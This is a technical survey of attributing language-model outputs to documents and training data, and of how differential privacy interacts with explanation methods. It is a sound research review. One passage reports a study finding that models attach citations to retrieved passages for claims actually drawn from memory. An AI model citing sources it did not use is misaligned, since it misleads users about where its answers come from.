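Suppose a model has to say whether a bridge opened in 1911 or 1912. Without any document, it answers 1912 with probability 0.9 and 1911 with probability 0.1. With a document that gives the year as 1911, the probabilities become 0.45 for 1912 and 0.55 for 1911. The model can satisfy the definition exactly, with ε = δ = 0, by crediting the document in ten out of eleven cases where it answers 1911. The uncredited answers then have probabilities of 0.45 for 1912 and 0.05 for 1911, which is the original ratio of nine to one. Some answers of 1911 need no credit because the model would sometimes have given that answer without the document.

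An algorithm that always credits every document satisfies the definition, because the inequality then applies to no document. But such a list doesn't show which documents mattered. If the algorithm never credits anything, the condition "M does not credit i" is always true, and the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method for answering from retrieved documents without crediting them. The method generates a separate answer from each document and counts how many answers contain each word. Changing one document changes one answer, so the gap between two counts can change by at most 2. If a noisy test finds that the count for the kth most common word exceeds the next count by more than 2, the method gives the model the k most common words as hints for its final answer. Otherwise the model answers without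 the documents. A word that appears in only one answer will almost never pass this test, so the method loses facts found in a single document, for which credit would matter most.

A privacy guarantee for one answer also does not cover a series of questions, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many*. *Private-RAG* (2025) therefore uses a filter like Feldman and Zrnic's, but applies it to documents instead of training records.

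Between the two extremes, crediting a few examples can make a large difference. Livni and colleagues originally applied their definition to training, where the "documents" are training examples and the output is a trained model. Suppose a lender learns an income cutoff by taking the midpoint between the incomes of the highest-earning rejected applicant and the lowest-earning approved one. Removing any other applicant leaves the cutoff unchanged, so the lender needs to credit only these two. By contrast, no differentially private method can reliably learn such a cutoff from a fixed number of examples if incomes can take infinitely many values.

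Livni and colleagues prove that every two-way classification rule learnable in the standard theory remains learnable with exact credit, and that the number of credited examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. But the credit list may reveal private data, such as the incomes of the two applicants. The advantage disappears if the choice of whom to credit must also be differentially private. For rules that private methods cannot learn, the algorithm must then credit at least on the order of 1/α examples to reach an error rate of α. About that many public examples would be enough to learn the rule without any private data.

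### Correct credit for every token

*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies the definition to documents that a language model receives when it answers. The model writes one token at a time, and the paper shows that making the credit correct for each token and then combining the lists does not guarantee correct credit for the whole answer. Differential privacy does extend from single tokens to the whole answer, because the epsilons of successive tokens add up.

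Their counterexample has one document and two tokens, a and b. With a probability of 0.01 for a first token of a, the model works as follows:

- The first token is a with probability 0.01 and b with probability 0.99, whether or not the document is present. The model gives no credit for it.
- After a, the model without the document always writes b. With the document, it writes a and credits the document half the time, and writes b without credit the other half.
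- After b, the model always writes a. If the document is present, the model always credits it.

Each step satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. After a, for instance, the uncredited token is always b, exactly as it would be without the document. But the complete texts have these probabilities:

| Text | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.005, credited | 0 |
| ab | 0.005, uncredited | 0.01 |
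| ba | 0.99, credited | 0.99 |

When the model does not credit the document, the text is certain to be "ab". If the document is absent, "ab" has a probability of 0.01. The ratio of these probabilities is 100, so the complete text satisfies the definition with δ = 0 only if ε is at least 4.6. The ratio grows without limit as the first "a" becomes rarer.

The failure occurs because the credit decision at the second token also reveals information about the first. The model always credits the document after b, so an uncredited text must have begun with a. Part of the problem is that the credit after b is unnecessary. Without it, "ab" would make up about 0.5% of the uncredited texts, compared with 1% of the texts written without the document. The two shares would be much closer but would still differ by a factor of two, even though the credit for each token is exact and as sparing as possible.

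### Adding credit to an existing model

Cohen and Zhang also consider a separate program that adds credit to a finished model. The program can query the model for a token or a token's probability, but cannot inspect its internals. They prove that for some models that write texts of about ℓ tokens, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ), which nearly doubles with each additional token when texts are long.

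The proof uses a model that writes random zeros and ones. The document affects the output only after one secret string of ℓ digits, where it changes the odds of the final digit. Cohen and Zhang show that a program that credits as rarely as the definition allows must credit the document with a fixed probability whenever the prompt is a beginning of the secret string, and never otherwise. Anyone could use this program to find the string one digit at a time, by checking which next digit still leads to credit. Finding the string with the original model takes on the order of 2^ℓ queries, because shorter prompts reveal nothing useful about it, so the program must do most of that search itself.

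This result holds in the worst case, when δ is 0 and the program must preserve the probability of every text exactly. The probability that the program credits the document must also differ from the minimum by less than 0.5, since otherwise the program could credit everything. Access to the model's internals might make the task easy. For the models in the proof, someone who knows the secret string can work out the right credit at once.

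The same models give a reason to doubt the definition itself. Suppose the secret string has 20 digits, and the document reduces the probability of a final 0 after that string from 0.5 to 0.05. When the prompt is empty, the document changes fewer than one text in a million. Yet with ε = δ = 0, the program must credit the document in at least 90% of its responses. The uncredited texts must follow the same distribution as texts written without the document, and the secret string followed by 0 is now only a tenth as likely as before, so the uncredited texts can make up at most a tenth of the total.

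Cohen and Zhang conclude that the definition may be unsuitable, or that allowing a positive δ or small changes in the texts might fix it. In this example, a δ of one in a million would remove the need for credit on the empty prompt. But it would not help with a more common text that the document makes much rarer.

### Context influence

Measuring how a document affected one particular response is much easier than guaranteeing correct credit for every possible response. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced a measure called context influence for this purpose. For a passage Dᵢ within the supplied text D, and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

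τᵢ = Σₜ |log p(yₜ | D, x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | D without Dᵢ, x, y₍<t₎)|,

where x is the question and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before yₜ. The passage can be a single token, a longer stretch or the whole of D.

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio that differential privacy limits, computed for the actual data and token instead of the worst case. A token that the passage makes twice as likely adds log 2, or 0.69. Summing absolute values can overstate the effect on the whole response. If a passage doubles the probability of one token and halves that of the next, its influence is 1.39, although the two-token response is equally likely with or without the passage.

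Flemings and colleagues designed the measure to find out when a model leaks private text from its prompt. Counting copied words can mislead, because a model may have learned the same text in training. They compared two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, OPT and GPT-Neo. Of the two, only GPT-Neo was trained on medical abstracts from the PubMed database. Each model wrote 1,000 responses of up to 50 tokens to medical questions, with an abstract supplied, and 1,000 summaries of news articles. The table also includes the larger LLaMA 3 8B. They measured the influence of the whole supplied text, and counted a response as copied if at least half of its tokens came directly from that text.

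| Model | Influence, medical | Copied responses, medical | Influence, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 45.66 | 47 | 85.23 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 38.79 | 54 | 77.87 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 37.01 | 58 | 64.61 |

GPT-Neo copied slightly more than OPT from the medical abstracts, but they influenced it 15% less. Flemings and colleagues attribute this to its training on such abstracts. That may explain only part of the gap, because GPT-Neo's influence was also 9% lower on news. (Another table in the paper gives GPT-Neo the same news figure as OPT, probably by mistake.)

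They also varied how much weight the model gave to the supplied text, by mixing its logits with and without that text. For LLaMA 3 on news, raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 increased the influence from 64.61 to 98.99 and the number of copied responses from 285 to 429. The summaries' overlap with the reference summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, rose from 17.4 to 19.2. A weight of 0.5 reduced the influence to 15.97 and the copied responses to 8, but the overlap fell to 10.3. In tests with OPT, the supplied text had the most influence on the first ten tokens of a response, and passages near its beginning had more influence than later ones.

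The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, and it does not work for models that always choose the most likely token. Flemings and colleagues also warn that it does not account for how confident a model is, so scores from different models are not fully comparable.

A follow-up, *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (Flemings, Gan and colleagues, 2025), turns the measurement into a limit to protect private worked examples in a prompt. For each example, the method mixes the model's logits with and without that example, giving the example as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of the distribution without examples. Randomly sampling each token then provides privacy without added noise. In a test on summarising conversations, the method reached ε = 2 with a ROUGE-L score 0.3% lower than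 with unprotected examples. The keyword method of *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which Flemings also worked on, applies a similar limit to retrieved documents.

Other researchers use similar comparisons to find sources. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model did not choose. Removing each of n parts requires n further runs of the model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that n runs are often unnecessary. If the model's output satisfies a stability condition, the number of runs needed to estimate all n effects depends on the permitted error, not on n.

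### Several documents with the same fact

If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. Each then has a context influence near zero, even though removing both would change the answer.

Counterfactual credit attribution handles this case better because it compares credit lists as well as texts. Suppose documents A and B both state a fact that the model would never produce without at least one of them. If the model does not credit B, its text and credit list must match those it would produce with A alone, which would have to credit A. The model must therefore credit A or B, but it need not credit both, so one author may receive nothing.

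Duplicates are common in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long documents such as financial reports, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. In 19.5% of the test questions, a required fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed as its source. A check by human reviewers suggested the true share was about 30%.

They then gave four models pages containing both the listed source and a copy, and masked parts of them. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they masked only the listed source but became wrong when they also masked every known copy. Masking random lines covering the same area had much less effect. The effect of masking the copies was large for all four models, though each had only 25 to 32 correct answers. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*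 (2026) likewise finds that scores based on removing one passage fail when the prompt contains near-duplicates.

Removing all the copies at once shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which works like LIME but removes passages at random. When copies were present, the listed source received about a third of the score a sole source would get, and all the copies together received about as much as a sole source.

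Such shares express degrees of credit, unlike counterfactual credit attribution, which treats a document that supplied one minor detail the same as one that supplied the whole answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) instead divides an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from these scores. If two sources cover the same point, the more relevant one receives more credit. But these scores measure support, and a source can support an answer without having influenced it.

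### What the model already knew

A model may also have learned a fact from its training data. The document that states the fact then has little influence on the output, so the counterfactual definition doesn't require crediting it, even if it is the best evidence a reader could check.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models further on cybersecurity documents and then included passages from those documents in prompts. The scores from three removal-based methods fell after the training, and the order of the passages changed considerably. Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as unfaithful. The scores are reasonable as a measure of whether a passage changed the answer, but misleading if a reader takes a low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant. The scores also could not be used to identify which passages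 the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models sometimes cite retrieved documents for claims they made from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, they counted the claim as coming from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away, perhaps because the model detected implausible dates.

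In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, although no passage still contained the claimed fact. Counterfactual credit attribution does not rule out these citations, because it allows a model to credit documents that had no effect. Removing passages one at a time detected these citations poorly. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this test correctly identified which was which 54% to 67% of the time.

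Neither context influence nor the version of counterfactual credit attribution that Cohen and Zhang studied credits the training data behind a remembered fact. Applying counterfactual credit attribution to training, as Livni and colleagues do, would produce one fixed list of credited texts for the whole model, not a list of the texts that contributed to a particular answer. Cohen and Zhang suggest treating training and answering as a single process, but leave this for future work. They expect it to be difficult because even the corresponding methods in differential privacy are complicated, and credit does not add up across tokens as privacy loss does.

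## Keeping the training data private

An explanation can reveal information about the people in the training data, as can a list of credited examples. A developer can reduce this risk by training the model with DP-SGD or by adding noise to the explanations. The two methods do not protect the same data, and DP-SGD can also change what the explanations show.

### Private training does not limit feature sensitivity

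DP-SGD limits how much one training record can change the trained model, but not how much one feature can change a prediction. Two extreme models show that neither property implies the other.

Suppose a lender ignores its customer records and always uses the model f(x) = 1000·x₁, where x₁ is income on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure M returns this model for every dataset, so Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] for any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of models. M is therefore differentially private with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee, even though moving income from 0 to 1 changes the model's output by 1,000.

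Suppose the procedure looks up the salary of one customer, Maria, and returns a model that outputs this number for every input. If she earns $48,200, then f(x) = 48,200 for every x, so every feature has a sensitivity of 0. But anyone who runs the model once learns her salary. The procedure always returns this model on the original dataset and never returns it on a neighbouring dataset where she earns $48,300, so no finite ε can satisfy the inequality.

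A small ε is therefore no evidence that a loan model ignores an applicant's religion, and low feature sensitivities are no evidence that the model protects its training data.

Differentially private training protects the training data when explanations use only the trained network and an input supplied by the user. Further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee, so the developer can publish any number of these explanations without increasing the network's ε.

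### Explanations of privately trained networks

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, tested whether the explanations of a private network can replace those of an ordinary one. They trained three types of image-recognition network to classify chest x-rays as tuberculosis, pneumonia or normal. For each type, they trained one ordinary network and six with DP-SGD, at ε values from 0.4 to 10. They explained predictions for 600 test images with five derivative-based methods, and compared the explanations where the private and ordinary networks predicted the same class.

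Manna and Sett first measured the share of pixels whose scores had opposite signs in the two explanations, and allowed at most 15%. For integrated gradients and a related method, Grad-Shap, the share exceeded 45%, close to the 50% expected from random signs. Grad-CAM exceeded the limit for 30% to 40% of the images. Plain gradient scores could not fail this test, because Manna and Sett used their absolute values.

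For the methods and images that passed, they compared the order of the positive pixels using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average never exceeded 0.32. At that value, the two explanations put 66% of pixel pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

The private networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, except on normal x-rays at low ε, so a failure to learn does not explain the mismatch. Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods do not work with differentially private models. But they did not compare two ordinary networks trained separately, whose explanations might also have differed. Suppose two adjacent pixels always have the same brightness in real images. If one network used the left pixel and another used the right, they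 would make identical predictions but have different gradient scores.

The correlation between explanations also did not rise as ε increased from 0.4 to 10, even though DP-SGD adds less noise at higher ε. This suggests that noise was not the main cause of the differences, which may instead have come from gradient clipping, the longer training of the private networks, or ordinary variation between runs.

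Manna and Sett looked for the cause inside the networks. The internal activity of the private and ordinary networks was similar in the first layers and less similar in later ones. They also compared the derivatives of the output with respect to each layer. For nearly every layer, a statistical test showed no significant relationship between the two networks' derivatives. They took this to mean that the derivatives are independent, but such a test can miss a real relationship, especially with at most 600 images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the same test showed a relationship in all but the last two or three layers of one type of network at ε = 4 and ε = 7.

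Two other details weaken the study. In about 30% of cases, the private and ordinary networks reportedly agreed on no more than half of the images. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy, because two networks that each classify 95% of a set of images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. The privacy guarantee is weaker than it appears from ε alone, because δ should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of images in the dataset. The study used a δ of 0.001 with about 6,000 images, which is about six times 1/n.

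The private network is a different function from the ordinary one, so its explanations could differ from the ordinary network's and still be accurate. Such a difference would matter mainly to a hospital that wants to learn about its ordinary network from the explanations of a private copy.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, did find that stronger privacy changed explanations more. They trained networks on movie reviews and photographs of faces, with these test accuracies:

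| Data | Ordinary | ε = 10 | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 83.6% | 81% | 74% | 52% |
| Faces | 84.3% | 80% | 62% | 51% |

Explanations at ε = 0.5 differed much more from the ordinary network's explanations than those at ε = 10 did. In one photograph, the important pixels were scattered at random at ε = 0.5, much like the PLIS maps of networks trained with DP-SGD. At higher values of ε, they included the area around the lips. Movie reviews are classified as either positive or negative, so an accuracy of 52% is close to guessing. The scattered scores may be a correct explanation of a network that has learned almost nothing.

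### Rule lists and tables

Explanations seem to change less in simpler models. *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (Ly, Ferry and colleagues, 2024) studies models made of a few if-then rules, which a person can read directly. The paper's algorithm builds a list one rule at a time, choosing the one with the lowest Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes remain after the rule divides the records. To protect the data, it adds noise to each rule's impurity before choosing.

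The global sensitivity of the Gini impurity is 0.5, which is very large for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. This worst case occurs when only one record is left to classify. With n records left, the local sensitivity is 2n/(n + 1)², or about 0.002 for n = 1,000. Ly and colleagues therefore derived its smooth sensitivity, which allows much less noise when many records remain.

The table compares the seven most important features of the private and ordinary rule lists on census data about income. It gives the average share of these features that the lists had in common.

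| Basis for the noise | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth sensitivity | 54% | 68% |
| Global sensitivity | 32% | 31% |

How well an explanation is preserved at a given ε therefore depends on how much noise the method needs to reach that ε. (The smooth version has a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small δ.) However, a list had at most five rules, and each rule for these data used a single feature. At least two of the top seven features therefore had no importance, and how the program broke ties may have affected the overlap.

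With smooth sensitivity and ε = 10, accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.5% on the income data, which cover 48,842 people. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, it fell from 71.1% to 68.3%.

In *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)*, Adamczewski, Harder and Park (2020) compared ordinary and private neural networks. Their method multiplies each feature by a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and searches for the weights that make the fixed network predict best. It returns a probability distribution over the weights, so the researchers could measure how much a private network's distribution differed from an ordinary network's.

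On the hospital readmission data, stronger privacy moved the distribution further and made the weights more equal, but the most important features stayed important. On the income data, family relationship, which had been the most important feature, lost importance as the noise increased, while age and marital status gained. An entry such as "husband" shows that a person is married, so the private networks may have been using similar information from another column.

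Both studies ranked columns across a whole dataset, while Manna and Sett compared thousands of pixels within single images. Private training probably changes column rankings less because there are fewer features to rank and because averaging over many people removes some of the noise.

### How explanations leak membership

An explanation of an ordinary model can help an attacker find out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick demonstrated such attacks using feature attributions. Patel and colleagues cite this work, as do Manna and Sett.

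This can work partly because networks are often more confident about their training examples, and the derivatives of a probability p shrink as it approaches 1. With two classes and equal logit derivatives, these derivatives are proportional to p(1 − p), so the gradient scores are about 16 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.8. An attacker who sees unusually small scores for a record may suspect that the network was trained on it.

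The risk depends on the model. Ly and colleagues tried several attacks on their ordinary rule lists and had little success, because a list with so few rules has very few distinct outputs. They also calculated an upper limit on an attacker's success, where guessing scores 0.5. On the credit data, this limit was 0.524 for ordinary lists and 0.516 for private ones, so private training slightly reduced a risk that was already small on this measure.

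Explanations can also leak data that the developer uses only to compute them. The global scores of Horel and colleagues are based on averages of squared derivatives over the training examples, so publishing the scores uses those examples again, even if the network itself is private. If no derivative exceeds L in magnitude and the network stays fixed, replacing one of n examples changes a feature's average squared derivative by at most L²/n. A publisher can add noise on this scale to the average and then take the square root.

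### Noise for Quantitative Input Influence

Datta and colleagues calculated similar limits for Quantitative Input Influence, which measures the effect of replacing a feature with random values. Let D be a dataset of n people who supply the replacement values, and let c be a fixed classifier that returns 0 or 1. The influence of feature i on the decision about a person x is

c(x) − (1/n) · Σ c(x with feature i taken from u),

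where the sum runs over all people u in D. Replacing one person in D, other than x, changes one term of the sum by at most 1. The sensitivity of this influence is therefore 1/n.

Other measures, such as the probability that a random replacement changes a person's decision, average over x as well as u. This average has n² terms, one for each pair. Each person appears in n terms as x and n terms as u, with one term in both groups, so replacing a person changes the average by at most (2n − 1)/n², slightly less than 2/n. For the 32,561 people in the income data that Datta and colleagues used, noise at ε = 1 has a scale of only about 0.00006.

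Shapley values need at most twice as much noise as the influences used to compute them. A Shapley value is an average of differences, each between the influences of two sets of features. If one person can change each influence by at most Δ, they can change each difference, and therefore the average, by at most 2Δ.

#### Small groups

Measures that compare groups need more noise, because one person can have a large effect on the average of a small group. In a group of m people, changing one person's decision changes the approval rate by 1/m. To find a feature's influence on the gap between two groups, the analyst subtracts the gap after random replacement from the original gap. Each gap can change by 1/m, where m is the size of the smaller group, which gives a sensitivity of 2/m. (This calculation by Datta and colleagues ignores the person's role as a source of replacement values for everyone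 else, but for the smallest groups below, that adds only about 1%.)

Datta and colleagues considered a result useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, and calculated how often this would happen at ε = 1. Laplace noise with a scale of 2/m exceeds 0.005 in either direction with probability

exp(−0.005 · m/2) = exp(−0.0025m).

The table shows that the printed probabilities are much lower than the correct ones. Each row compares one group with everyone else, and m is the size of the smaller side. Six of the seven printed probabilities match 2·exp(−0.01m), a formula that treats the noise as a quarter of its actual size and then doubles the probability.

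| Group, as labelled in the data | m | Printed probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 10,771 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| White | 4,745 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000007 |
| Black | 3,124 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0004 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,039 | 0.00006 | 0.07 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 311 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Other | 271 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

For the group of 311 people, the noise would therefore make the result useless by this standard almost half the time, instead of one time in twelve. For the larger groups, the correction makes little practical difference.

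The threshold of 0.005 is strict, however. Marital status accounted for 0.09 of the gap between men and women in these data. For a group of 311, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so an influence of 0.09 would still be visible. But a full report covers 13 features, and splitting a total ε of 1 equally among their scores raises the standard deviation to 0.12, which would hide that influence.

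#### Sensitivity at a given dataset

Datta and colleagues define sensitivity for a given dataset, so their sensitivity is local, not global. This causes no problem for the measures with limits of 1/n and 2/n, because those limits hold for every dataset of n people.

For groups, the noise scale of 2/m depends on the private data, because m is the size of the smaller group. If replacing one person increases m from 311 to 312, the noise becomes slightly smaller. At a distance t from the true value, this alone changes the ratio of the two densities by a factor of about e^(t/2). That factor has no upper limit, so no finite ε is valid for every possible output. With 311 people, the failure is negligible, since the noise exceeds 1 with a probability of only about e⁻¹⁵⁵, and a tiny δ could cover it. In a group of one or two people, such large noise is common, and its size could help reveal who belongs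 to the group.

A publisher can avoid this by choosing a minimum group size in advance and setting the noise for that size, but must then check privately that the group is large enough. Ly and colleagues had a similar problem because their smooth sensitivity assumes a minimum number of remaining records. They compare a noisy count with a threshold that includes a safety margin. In their experiments, this check had up to a 1% chance of letting the algorithm continue with too few records, far more than the δ they report.

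The limits also assume a fixed classifier. If the lender trained it on the same people, removing one of them could change the classifier and therefore every term in the sum. Noise on the scale of 1/n protects people as sources of replacement values, but not as training examples.

### Noise for local explanations

Patel and colleagues designed a private method for explanations like LIME's, which approximate the model near one input z by a linear function. They use a dataset of m records, called the explanation dataset, and search for the list of coefficients φ that minimises

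(1/m) · Σ α(d) · (φ·(x − z) − f(x))².

Here f(x) is the model's output for a record x, d is the distance from x to z, and α(d) is a weight that gives records closer to z more influence. The method finds φ by gradient descent and adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at each step, much as DP-SGD does when it trains a network.

To set the noise, the analyst needs a limit on how much one record can contribute to the gradient. This contribution is

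(2/m) · α(d) · (φ·(x − z) − f(x)) · (x − z).

The method keeps the length of φ at or below 1, so φ·(x − z) is at most d in size. If f(x) lies between −1 and 1, the difference in brackets is at most d + 1. The vector x − z has length d, so the contribution has a length of at most 2·α(d)·d·(d + 1)/m. To keep this below c/m for a chosen constant c, the weight must satisfy

α(d) ≤ c / (2d(d + 1)).

The weight of distant records must therefore fall at least as fast as the inverse square of their distance. A weight of 1/d falls too slowly, because the limit on a record's contribution is then 2(d + 1)/m, which grows without bound as d increases. If distances in the dataset have a maximum, the limit stays finite, but the noise must be large enough to cover a record at that distance.

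Patel and colleagues use a weight of 1 for nearby records and the largest permitted weight for all others. With c = 1, records within a distance of 0.37 get full weight, while a record at a distance of 10 gets a weight of 1/220. They also suggest the weight exp(−d²), but they mistakenly say it satisfies the condition with c = 1. In fact, 2d(d + 1)·exp(−d²) reaches 1.53 at d ≈ 0.86, which is above the limit of 1. An analyst who used this weight with noise set for c = 1 would add about a third less noise than needed.

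Larger explanation datasets need less noise. With about 8.8 million movie reviews and ε = 0.1, the private explanations shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's. With 12,156 photographs of faces, the explanations looked meaningful when ε was above 0.07.

#### Many explanations

These values of ε apply to one explanation, and the privacy losses from repeated requests add up. Simple addition gives a total ε of 15 for 1,500 explanations at ε = 0.01 each.

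Patel and colleagues reduce privacy loss by reusing published explanations. If a new input is very close to one that the system has already explained, the system returns the earlier explanation with no further privacy loss. Otherwise, it looks for a published explanation that nearly fits the new input and starts the search for φ there. In the fastest version, the search took an average of 28 steps on the movie reviews and 43 on a set of income data, compared with a maximum of 300.

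Once the system has used up its total ε, it can still explain new inputs by fitting linear functions to its published explanations. This causes no further privacy loss, but these explanations are less accurate.

#### The training data

The noise in this method protects the explanation dataset but gives the training data almost no protection. In the worst case, one training record could change the model's output for all m records in the explanation dataset. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one explanation record then becomes a guarantee of about mε for one training record. On the income data, with about 1.5 million records and ε = 0.01, mε is roughly 15,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

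Patel and colleagues show that no general proof could do much better. They describe a training procedure whose model labels every input +1 if the training data includes a certain record and −1 otherwise. Almost any useful explanation of that model would reveal whether the record was in the data.

A developer who wants to protect both datasets therefore needs private training as well as noise in the explanations. If the same people are in both datasets, their total ε is the sum of the ε for training and the ε for all the explanations.

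### Noise on a finished heatmap

Manna and Sett propose keeping the ordinary network and adding noise to its heatmaps, which avoids any loss of accuracy. Their system divides a heatmap into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, averages each square, and adds Laplace noise to the averages. The doctor receives the noisy heatmap and the predicted label, but not the probabilities.

The scale of the noise depends on the assumption that neighbouring heatmaps differ in at most 16 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the sensitivity is 255 × 16/14² = 20.8, and the scale at ε = 4 is 5.2. The doctors whom Manna and Sett consulted found the heatmaps useful at ε = 4 and above. The structural similarity between the noisy and original heatmaps averaged between 0.43 and 0.56, where 1 means identical.

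This guarantee gives the training data no useful protection. Removing one training record changes the network's weights and could therefore change every pixel of a heatmap. A 224 by 224 heatmap has 50,176 pixels, 3,136 times the assumed 16, so by the group argument ε could rise from 4 to more than 12,000. The system also discards noisy heatmaps that differ too much from the originals, and the stated ε does not account for what this selection reveals.

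The label also comes from the unprotected network, which Manna and Sett acknowledge as a remaining risk. LUCID, the 2025 system that randomises labels when one training record might have changed them, could reduce this risk, though it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points in its own tests. LUCID's guarantee covers only the labels, so a heatmap of the same network would still need separate protection.

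## Checking whether an explanation is right

A convincing explanation can still misdescribe the model. A reviewer can first try the explanation method on models for which the correct explanation is known, then remove the features it ranks highest, randomise the network's weights, and compare the changes in the prediction that the scores imply with those that occur. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

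### Models with known answers

*Introducing δ-XAI* (De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues, 2024) tested Shapley values and its own explanation method on the formula Y = 100X₁ + 50X₂ + 50X₃. It added a fourth feature that had a correlation of 0.99 with X₁ but did not appear in the formula. Changing this feature never changes Y, so its correct score is zero, and both methods passed this test.

Even when the formula is known, the correct ranking of features depends on the precise question being asked. In another test, two methods gave different rankings, each correct for the question it addressed. The formula was 1000X₁ + 50X₂ + 50X₃, each feature averaged zero, and the input was (0, 0, 2), which gives an output of 100. Shapley values put X₃ first, because it alone differs from its average and it accounts for the whole 100. The method of De Carlo and colleagues put X₁ first, because outputs near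 100 are rare unless X₁ is close to zero.

With neural networks, researchers can design the training data so that they know what the network must use. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. To confirm that the second network relied on the caption, they tested it with the caption alone, where it was right 98% of the time, and with the picture alone, where it was right 50% of the time.

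Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed which half each network used. They were right 47% of the time with gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, about as often as by chance. With a fourth method they were right 88% of the time, but Yeh and colleagues had computed that method's scores by altering one half of the image at a time, which made the answer much easier to see. Each percentage comes from only 32 guesses. In a similar test, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that heatmaps did highlight the right object when a network had learned to name either the digit or the shape in an image.

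The features known to be related to the correct answer can differ from the features a model is known to use. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to the correct answer Y. The best model computes X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly, so X₂ gets as much weight as X₁. X₁ might be a patient's blood pressure and X₂ the patient's age. Age by itself may not help predict a disease, but a model can use it to correct the blood pressure reading.

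Haufe and colleagues count the weight on X₂ as a failure, because people would conclude that X₂ is associated with Y. But the weight describes the model correctly, since the output rises by 1 when X₂ rises by 1 and X₁ stays fixed. A reviewer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data.

### Removing the top-ranked features

The simplest removal test replaces the highest-scoring features with an uninformative value and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model relied on those features. But the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

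*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to avoid this problem. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test images and trains a new network. If the new network is less accurate, the removed features contained information that the remaining ones could not replace. If accuracy stays the same, the removed features may have been unimportant, or other features may contain the same information. When features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

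ROAR has its own flaw, because retraining tests only what information is left in the data. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two independent yes-or-no features, where the correct answer always equals the first. Suppose an explanation method marks the first feature as important for some models and the second for others, and so reveals something about each model. When it marks the second, removing that feature leaves the answer in the data. If someone instead marks the first feature every time, removal always destroys the answer, so the ROAR result improves, although the new "explanation" is the same for every model.

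The same thing happens with real images. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, but when Song and colleagues did this, the average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter that spreads out the high scores improved it in 74. In ROAD, a later variant of the test, the figures were 78 and 76. This is probably because maps score better in ROAR when they remove connected areas. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area.

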